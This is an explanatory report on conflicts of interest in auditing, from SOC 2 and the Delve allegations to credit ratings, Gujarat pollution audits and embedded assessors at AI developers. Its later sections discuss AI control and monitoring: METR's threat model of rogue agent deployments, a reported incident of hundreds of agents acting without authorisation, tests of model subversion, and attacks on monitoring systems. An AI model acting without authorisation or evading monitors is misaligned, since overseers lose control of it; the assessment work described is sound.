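
### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports, and only a licensed accounting firm may sign one. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity (whether a system does its work completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy. The AICPA has proposed updating the criteria, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

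| Part of the report | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The accounting firm | The auditor's overall conclusion |
| Assertion | The company | A signed promise that the company's account is accurate |
| System description | The company | Products, infrastructure and security measures |
| List of controls | The company, often with an adviser | The specific measures for the auditor to test |
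| Tests and results | The accounting firm | What the auditor did to test each control, and what it found |

The AICPA's criteria are general. They require a company to restrict access to its systems, for example, but the company chooses how. A company that promises little can therefore get as clean a report as one that promises a lot.

A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report, which customers usually prefer, also covers whether the controls worked over several months. A clean Type II report means that the auditor tested the listed controls and found that they worked during that period. It is not a certification, as an AICPA executive explained on a Journal of Accountancy podcast. Readers can't tell from the report whether the system is secure today or whether the company left out an important product. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises customers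 to ask which systems the auditor tested and when, what has changed since and how independent the auditor was.

For the invoice agent, an honest auditor might confirm that the supplier cancels former employees' logins and reviews changes to its code. But if the supplier has not listed a control on payment size, the auditor has no reason to test whether a payment of 86,400 gets past a limit of 50,000. The bank could then have a clean report that doesn't cover the guardrail it cares about most.

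### The allegations against Delve

Large customers often refuse to buy software without a SOC 2 report, and preparing for one can take a small company months. Delve, one of several firms that sell tools to collect the evidence, promised to use AI to cut the work to days. Two MIT dropouts started it in 2023. It went through the start-up programme Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* put the company's value at $300 million.

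In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve of faking much of the work. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence. According to DeepDelver, accounting firms then signed the reports without real checks.

The main evidence came from a spreadsheet with links to draft reports. In December 2025 hundreds of Delve's customers learned that it was open to the public. DeepDelver later analysed the text of 494 SOC 2 reports linked from it and found the same sentence about security software in all but one. Some drafts included the auditor's conclusions before the customer had filled in the description of its own company. One had the cover of one accounting firm and the licence number of another.

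The 259 Type II reports are the hardest to explain innocently. In every one, the auditor could not test whether the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left during the period. All 259 also recorded no security incidents and no significant staff changes. If each company had a generous 99% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7%. At 90%, it would be about one in 700 billion.

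Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it calls itself an automation platform and says it does not issue reports. Later, while announcing new support for its customers, it added that independent, licensed audit firms collect the evidence and issue the reports. In another reply, it said that every compliance platform uses policy templates and that the anonymous posts relied on cherry-picked screenshots.

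Templates are a good explanation for part of this, since two start-ups with the same adviser would sensibly list the same controls in the same words. But templates don't explain how auditors could reach the same finding about the customers of 259 different companies, unless the finding was a placeholder that the auditors later replaced. DeepDelver compared some of the drafts with the final versions and found that the only difference in the text was a digital signature. A handful of comparisons doesn't establish whether the auditors replaced the finding in the other drafts. The accounting firms' working papers would, because they should record what each auditor tested and when.

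DeepDelver is an anonymous, unhappy customer, which is a reason for caution. The writer also admits, against their own interest, that the company adopted Delve's policies knowing they were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. This is perhaps the most useful detail for understanding the conflict of interest. The customer wanted to close deals, Delve wanted a happy customer, and the accounting firm presumably wanted more work. An inaccurate report would have harmed none of them, only the customer's own customers, who had no part in preparing it.

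The price was a warning too. Delve first asked DeepDelver's company for $15,000. When the company mentioned a competitor, Delve offered the SOC 2 report for $6,000 and added certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard, and 200 hours of penetration testing. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration testing, that would be $30 an hour, with nothing left for the two audits. Either Delve was selling at a large loss or some of the work would not be done.

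Some buyers found the gaps without any leak. They asked DeepDelver's company for the penetration test itself, and it lost several deals because it had never done one. Other buyers accepted the report without checking further. A bank choosing an agent can follow the stricter buyers with little effort by asking for two or three of the documents behind the report.

Buyers had little chance of noticing the pattern. Companies usually share SOC 2 reports in confidence, so each buyer sees only its own suppliers' reports, and three months without a departing customer looks unremarkable in a single report. If auditors had been required to file every report in a register, the AICPA could have found the repetition with a simple text search.

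### What followed

Y Combinator removed Delve in early April, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. Accorp, which DeepDelver identified as Delve's preferred SOC 2 auditor, has denied any affiliation with Delve, Development Corporate reported.

The affair affected AI suppliers because many of Delve's customers were young AI companies. DeepDelver's examples include reports for Cluely, an AI assistant, and Browser Use, whose software lets AI agents operate a web browser. Inc. reported that Wispr Flow, which sells AI dictation, 11x, which sells AI sales agents, and Lovable, whose AI builds apps, were moving to Delve's rivals. According to Infinity Compliance, Lovable has said that it is not a Delve customer, but this may mean only that it had already left. The allegation is that nobody independent checked these companies' security, which may still have been good.

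IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may face liability. That gives buyers a reason to read reports more carefully, but it does little to help a small firm that can't judge them.

The AICPA first warned about "fast and easy" reports on 1 February, some weeks before the allegations, according to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows*. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA also advised accountants who review other accounting firms' work about the risks of doing SOC 2 reports in high volume.

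However, peer review is a weak safeguard against a determined offender. Firms in the programme have a review once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so a firm that signs 500 reports a year could sign 1,500 between reviews. The firm also normally picks and pays its own reviewer, although a supervising body must approve the choice, so peer review has the same conflict of interest as the original audit.

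SOC 2 has no inspector as strict as the one for audits of listed companies. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, a year after paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can fine or ban them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Journal of Accountancy reported that the board found significantly fewer audits with too little evidence behind them in its 2025 inspections than in 2024. One year's improvement may not last, but the finding is based on inspectors' review of audit files.

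### Borrowers who pay for their own ratings

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, usually on a scale with AAA at the top. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscribing to them. Moody's began charging the borrowers, or issuers, in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For four years the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, with issuers paying Moody's and investors paying S&P.

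*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was stronger, because the bonds promised higher fees or had lower credit quality. A stronger economy can't easily explain the rise, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

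The study leaves open whether S&P had become too generous or had previously been too strict. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) is more favorable to the issuer-pay model, finding that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, compared with investor-paid ones. A borrower will presumably show more of its books to an agency it has hired. The pattern Jiang and colleagues found fits a conflict of interest well, but it doesn't rule out better information, since private information is most useful when a borrower's credit is doubtful. Deciding between the two explanations would require checking whether the particular bonds whose ratings S&P raised defaulted as rarely as their new grades implied.

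Making investors pay would not remove the conflict, because an investor who already owns a bond wants it to have a high rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study that found that clients' positions are likely to bias investor-paid ratings, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors can counteract this. Operators of AI agents have a similar conflict. A bank wants a test to reveal an agent's faults before it buys the agent, but may prefer a favorable result once the agent is handling its payments.

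### Mortgage securities before 2008

The conflict was greatest in structured products. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the repayments in layers. The bottom layers absorbed the first losses, so an agency could rate the top layer AAA even if many of the mortgages were risky. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) pooled layers of other securities and divided them in the same way. A few large banks brought the agencies much of this business. They could adjust a deal until it got the rating they wanted, or take it to another agency.

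Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. Its employees told the commission that after the company went public, managers encouraged them to concentrate on revenue and market share.

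Much of this was honest error. Nearly everyone underestimated how far house prices could fall, including banks that kept these securities themselves. But there is evidence that error was not the only cause and that one agency had the knowledge to do better. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Griffin and Tang of two teams at the same agency. The team that monitored CDOs after their sale judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

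The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends issuer-pay. It found that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This supports the order of the ratings, but it doesn't help an investor who bought AAA securities expecting almost no defaults. If, to use invented numbers, 10% of the top grade and 60% of the bottom grade defaulted, the ranking would be correct but the top grade would still be badly wrong. A correct ranking may be enough for a buyer comparing two guardrails, but a buyer deciding whether either is safe enough also needs the ratings to reflect the actual level of risk.

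### Why reputation was not enough

Defenders of issuer-pay argue that reputation should keep the agencies honest. Their reasoning, as set out in *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, is that a rating is worth buying only if investors believe it, so no single fee should be large enough to justify losing their confidence. But the paper also notes that several studies have found the payment model affects the level of ratings.

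Bad ratings damage an agency's reputation slowly, because a bad mortgage rating could take years to show. By then the employee who approved it might have collected several bonuses and moved on. The large agencies also failed together, which left investors with no obviously better alternative. Many regulations and investment mandates required ratings, so investors could not simply stop using them. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017 to settle American government claims over their ratings, and both still lead the market.

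Arthur Andersen went from one of the world's five largest accounting firms to near extinction within a year of Enron's collapse. Its fate shows that a damaged reputation can hurt an auditor severely, but the prospect of that harm didn't prevent the audit failure.

Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that even a very concentrated audit market doesn't keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. In theory, having few auditors should make reporting more reliable, because each has more to lose.

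### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Most evidence about auditors' pay comes from comparing agencies or periods that also differed in other ways. Duflo and colleagues instead ran an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

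The system had many safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and close a plant that failed to submit an audit report.

None of this changed who chose and paid the auditor. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and some auditors sold reports for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). The researchers estimated that proper tests at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. As with Delve's offer of 200 hours of testing, the price was too low to cover the work. Auditors, factories and the regulator agreed that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator barely read them.

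The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile makers. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a price it negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
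| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges were good re-checkers because the rules barred them from auditing these factories, so they were not competing for the work. They sampled the same places as the auditors, with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

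Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors had put 73% of factories between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the colleges found only 19% in that range.

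The colleges' readings did not cluster just below the limit, as they would have if factories had been aiming there to save money. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please the client would have reported those low readings, so many of the auditors had probably taken no measurements and written down a number that would attract no attention.

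### What the new system changed

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of passing results in audits over re-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some misreporting continued, since they still reported far too many particle readings just below the limit.

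Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution changed little. Part of the estimate depends on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to believe the extreme readings were genuine.

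The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the cuts in pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Factories probably responded to accurate reports only when they expected the regulator to act on them. When its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

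Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they left out some of the factories' costs.

### Which change deserves the credit

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have required far more factories.

Paying auditors by accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. The pollution auditors reported at factories under the new system then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, after falling through the first year. The timing was not randomized, so anything else that affected only those factories at the start of the second year would distort the result. The evidence for the re-checks is weaker. Auditors who had recently been re-checked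 reported more accurately at factories under the old system, presumably because they now thought re-checks were possible there too.

The case for random assignment and the central pool rests only on reasoning, though the reasoning is good. If factories could still choose their auditors, they would avoid the strict ones. If the fee did not cover the tests, a randomly assigned auditor would still be tempted to make up the readings. And without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and change nothing, or accept a bribe on top of it. Adopting only the central pool because the whole package worked would therefore be risky.

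The experiment can rule out the possibility that honest firms replaced dishonest ones, because 15 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Within the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. Firms told the truth more often when they had less to lose by it, which suggests that changing how auditors earn their money matters more than finding more honest auditors.

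The results cover only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges might start colluding with the auditors they re-check, as the auditors had with the factories.

### Why few have copied it

As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. After Enron, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but this did not become law. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge banks upfront, so that an agency would earn something even if it disappointed the bank. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to structured products, similar to the Gujarat system. The final law asked the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never created the board.

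Companies that pay for audits have an obvious reason to want to keep choosing their auditors, but there are better objections to random assignment. An auditor may need months to understand a complicated client, and reassigning auditors every year wastes that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. AI has far fewer independent evaluators, and so far developers mostly decide which of them get access.

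### What AI guardrails lack

The Gujarat system worked because an engineering college could go back to the same chimney ten days later, take another sample and compare it with a legal limit. This method would suit SOC 2 reports well. For example, a second auditor could check whether a company had a penetration test by asking to see it. The AICPA could re-check a random 20% of reports using existing methods.

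Some guardrails would suit it too. If a payment tool is supposed to reject anything over 50,000, two testers who send it the same request should get the same answer. The same applies to the list of permitted destinations in Nvidia's OpenShell.

The method works much less well for a model's judgement, or for a watchdog that must recognise suspicious behaviour. No law limits how often an agent may take a prohibited action, and the result depends on which attacks the tester tries. If one auditor finds a failure rate of 2% and the re-checker finds 6%, both may have been honest and competent. Paying auditors by accuracy could even do harm, because the easiest way to match the re-checker is to run the same standard test, which the supplier could train its model to pass.

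Planted faults might partly replace the missing limit. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. A regulator or a group of large customers could hide known weaknesses in copies of a guardrail and count how many each auditor reports. This would show which auditors were careless or too friendly, even if nobody knew the guardrail's true failure rate. The supplier would have to provide the copies and keep the secret from its auditor. The test would reveal nothing about weaknesses that nobody had thought to plant.

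Even with a perfect auditor, someone has to act on the results. Gujarat's dirtiest factories reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. An AI developer with a bad report risks at most losing some customers, and under SOC 2 it can usually decide whether those customers see the report.

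## Outside assessors admitted by AI developers

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside assessors who learn how the companies train or monitor their models. SOC 2 auditors, who check a company's ordinary security, rarely learn this. An embedded assessor works for an outside evaluator but gets employee-like access inside the developer, usually with a company laptop, a desk and a view of unreleased models.

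Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such arrangements on 12 September 2026 in an essay calling for slower progress in AI, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. On the same day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations.

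### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, this prospective evaluator would belong to one of the industry's largest suppliers.

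OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which sells tools for analysing the inner workings of models. Apollo and Transluce published their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

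| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who pays | Anthropic supplies equipment and office space, and requires financial independence | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing, equipment and office space |
| What the assessor may see | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams see, but no customer data, privileged legal advice or, usually, model architecture | Code, data, training results and models relevant to agreed claims and periods | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
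| Whom the assessor may talk to | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Employees OpenAI has approved | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
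| What the assessor may say about the cuts | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they affected the conclusions |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi remarks that this looks more like contract work than an audit.

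OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026). A short delay is sensible when a finding would help an attacker. The delay needs a fixed limit, because a developer with a product launch approaching has a reason to keep asking for more time.

Either company can presumably end its arrangement, since both are voluntary. Expelling six people whose arrival it had advertised would bring Anthropic a lot of bad publicity. OpenAI could end its arrangement more easily by not inviting its assessors back, because Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while hoping for better access in the second assessment.

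### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-level or "employee-like" access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who notes that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

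Boeing's survey showed why this restriction matters. Nearly a third of the Boeing representatives who answered worried about the consequences of reporting pressure, even though they belonged to a unit with legal authority. An OpenAI engineer who has doubts about a safety test has less protection. OpenAI also recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the July break-in, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, their former colleagues have probably become more cautious.

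Another rule limits how Apollo can use what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof, perhaps in the logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and misunderstanding, but it also lets the company keep testimony out of the report when no written record exists.

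In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that assessors could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side publicly named a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

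The scope matters because of what Apollo has to check. It is assessing four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

One part of one training run can provide evidence about the first claim for that run, but almost none about the third.

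More data of the same kind would not solve this, although it would help an assessor find rare subversion. If subversion appears in one transcript out of 10,000, an assessor who examines 1,000 random transcripts has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Examining 30,000, which AI tools can do, raises the chance to about 95%. But if models misbehave only while working for OpenAI's staff, an assessor could read every training transcript and find nothing. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion, which would be a respectable result if Apollo explains why.

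Transluce has promised to publish what access it requests, what OpenAI approves or declines, and how this affects its conclusions. If Apollo and OpenAI published a similar list, with dates, readers could judge much of the dispute for themselves.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what outside assessors investigate and dictates different terms to each. Mother Jones has an interest too, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The objection is fair, but thezvi raises a more serious one, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to study internal incidents. The current agreements would not cover a repeat of the June decision to let the hacking test continue.

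### What METR learned from four developers

Greater access has already produced useful results. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the most capable models they were using internally, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored these models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that did not need any company's approval.

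METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed their means (what they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

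The July break-in was an unpleasant confirmation, though it did not quite match the event METR described. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together for days on something nobody had authorised, but as far as anyone knows they launched no secret copies of themselves.

David Rein, a METR researcher placed inside Anthropic, spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Outsiders who test a finished product through its public interface could not look for such weaknesses, or study a model that a company uses internally for months before releasing it.

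The same agreements limited the report. Any company could withdraw any time before approving its information for publication, and METR would not have mentioned it. Readers know that four companies stayed but can't tell whether a fifth withdrew. METR also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, so a bank choosing between two suppliers can learn from the report that the industry has a problem, but not which supplier has more of it.

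METR disclosed all this itself, including that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It says it stands by its conclusions. A second round, tentatively planned for late 2026, would be more informative if the companies gave up the right to withdraw without disclosure. They could still refuse to take part, but the public would know who had refused.

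### Measuring how much an assessment can show

Terms such as "deep access" make it hard to compare how much access assessors get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining the term. They write that evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time.

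In January 2026, Miles Brundage and a large group of colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, a common scale for how much confidence an audit can justify. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now leads a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing.

| Level | What it involves | Closest current arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, which still relies considerably on the company's own information | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
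| 2 | Deeper access and a wider look at the company, with less reliance on its word | METR at Anthropic, if it works as announced |
| 3 | Stronger and more sustained verification, which leaves the company less room to mislead | None |
| 4 | Continuous verification that should withstand deliberate deception | None |

The proposal recommends the first level as a baseline and the second as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The placements in the last column are rough, because the scale also depends on what the assessors do with their access. METR's team at Anthropic ranks as high as it does mainly because it can examine the company's incidents and practices as well as its models, and can talk freely to staff. It falls short of the third level because it mostly has to trust that the records it receives are complete.

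Reaching the highest level would require technology that doesn't fully exist. For instance, an auditor would need proof that a developer had disclosed every large training run. That proof might come from attested chips whose records the developer could not alter, but the auditor would then be relying on the chipmaker. For a bank buying an invoice agent, the second level would be a great improvement over a SOC 2 report. Two rival governments trying to enforce a treaty would want the fourth.

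The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, presents outside assessment as a way to confirm a company's internal results, test how robust they are and add expertise the company lacks. These are good reasons to hire an assessor, but a private report to the company would serve all three purposes. Customers and other people affected by the system need an assessor who will also say publicly when the company is wrong.

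Developers could improve their own checking without admitting outsiders. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, has argued that they need an internal audit function, a team of employees that checks the company's risk management and reports to the board instead of to managers. Such a team could ask why staff let a test continue after an alert, without negotiating for access to their messages. It could also tell outside assessors where to look.

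Internal auditors are sometimes better than outside ones. In 2002 the internal auditors of WorldCom, an American telephone company, uncovered a multibillion-dollar accounting fraud that its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed, and took it to the board's audit committee. At Barings bank, internal auditors flagged Nick Leeson's control of both trading and settlement, but management did not act in time. Internal auditing therefore depends on a board that is willing to act. Internal auditors also have the same conflict of interest as other employees when a finding threatens the whole company. They can supplement outside assessors at low cost, but they are a poor replacement for them.

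### What the assessors depend on

METR studies the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies make, so if it quarreled with OpenAI it could lose access to a large part of what it studies. An accounting firm with 500 clients can lose one with much less harm. METR would depend on the companies even if no money changed hands. It says its work relies on strong relationships with them, and that this influenced both the silent exit option and its fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

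Assessors can refuse developers' fees more easily than free computing, because running a large model for months costs more than most nonprofits can spare. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should help it refuse fees. It declined a fee for its July investigation but still used $400,000 of the developer's computing credit. Developers could instead pay into a common fund for assessors' computing, as Gujarat's factories in effect did for their auditors, so that no company would know which bill its money had paid.

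People also move between assessors and AI developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI. Someone who has trained models knows where to look for problems, but an assessor hoping for a job at a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols that include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Publishing a few numbers would also help, such as how many assessors a developer has hired in the past five years.

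A developer can also buy an evaluator outright. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, and according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, it considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, though the evaluator's investors now know how much a developer might pay for it.

The evaluators have written some rules for themselves. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. METR researchers outside the embedded team cannot see what that team sees, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects. METR also reviews the redactions in Anthropic's risk reports. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) compared the public and unredacted versions and judged the redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them.

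When Anthropic planned changes to another report that METR had already reviewed, METR published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see whether METR changed its mind because of new evidence or softened a criticism. Publishing both versions is a better protection than a general promise of independence, and it takes very little effort.

However, these rules depend on the evaluators' goodwill. Nobody regularly re-checks METR's findings the way the engineering colleges re-checked those of Gujarat's auditors. A second evaluator could re-check a random sample of them, but the developer would have to grant it access.

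### The benchmark that OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for measuring AI's progress, shows what can go wrong when an evaluator's terms are secret. Epoch AI, a research group, released it in November 2024. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

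OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said in January 2025 that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

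OpenAI may well have kept its promise, but a developer can benefit without training on the answers, since knowing what the problems look like can help it choose which training methods to keep. The announcement was also worth a great deal to OpenAI, and at that time outsiders could neither repeat the test nor see that OpenAI had paid for it.

Epoch responded by reserving a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. Suppose a model solves 30% of the problems its developer has seen, and then takes a test of 50 unseen problems of equal difficulty. If its true ability is 30%, it should solve about 15. Solving only five would be very suspicious, because the chance of scoring that low is less than one in 1,000. Solving ten would be inconclusive, because a model with a true ability of 30% would solve ten or fewer about 8% of the time. A reserved set of 50 can therefore detect blatant copying but not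 a modest advantage.

When Epoch tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the model, the amount of computing and the set of problems all differed from those in OpenAI's December test. But because the funding had come out late, many people were ready to believe that OpenAI had cheated, and Epoch had to use its credibility to defend an arrangement it could have announced at the start.

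Transluce did better by announcing its terms before its staff started work. Readers know they will see no results on internal-only models, so they won't take the lack of results to mean that Transluce found no problems.

### Secrecy and unwelcome findings

Some of the secrecy is necessary. A public description of how to hide an agent's actions from a monitor would help attackers, and Anthropic withholds model architecture partly because its evaluators may also work for competitors. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

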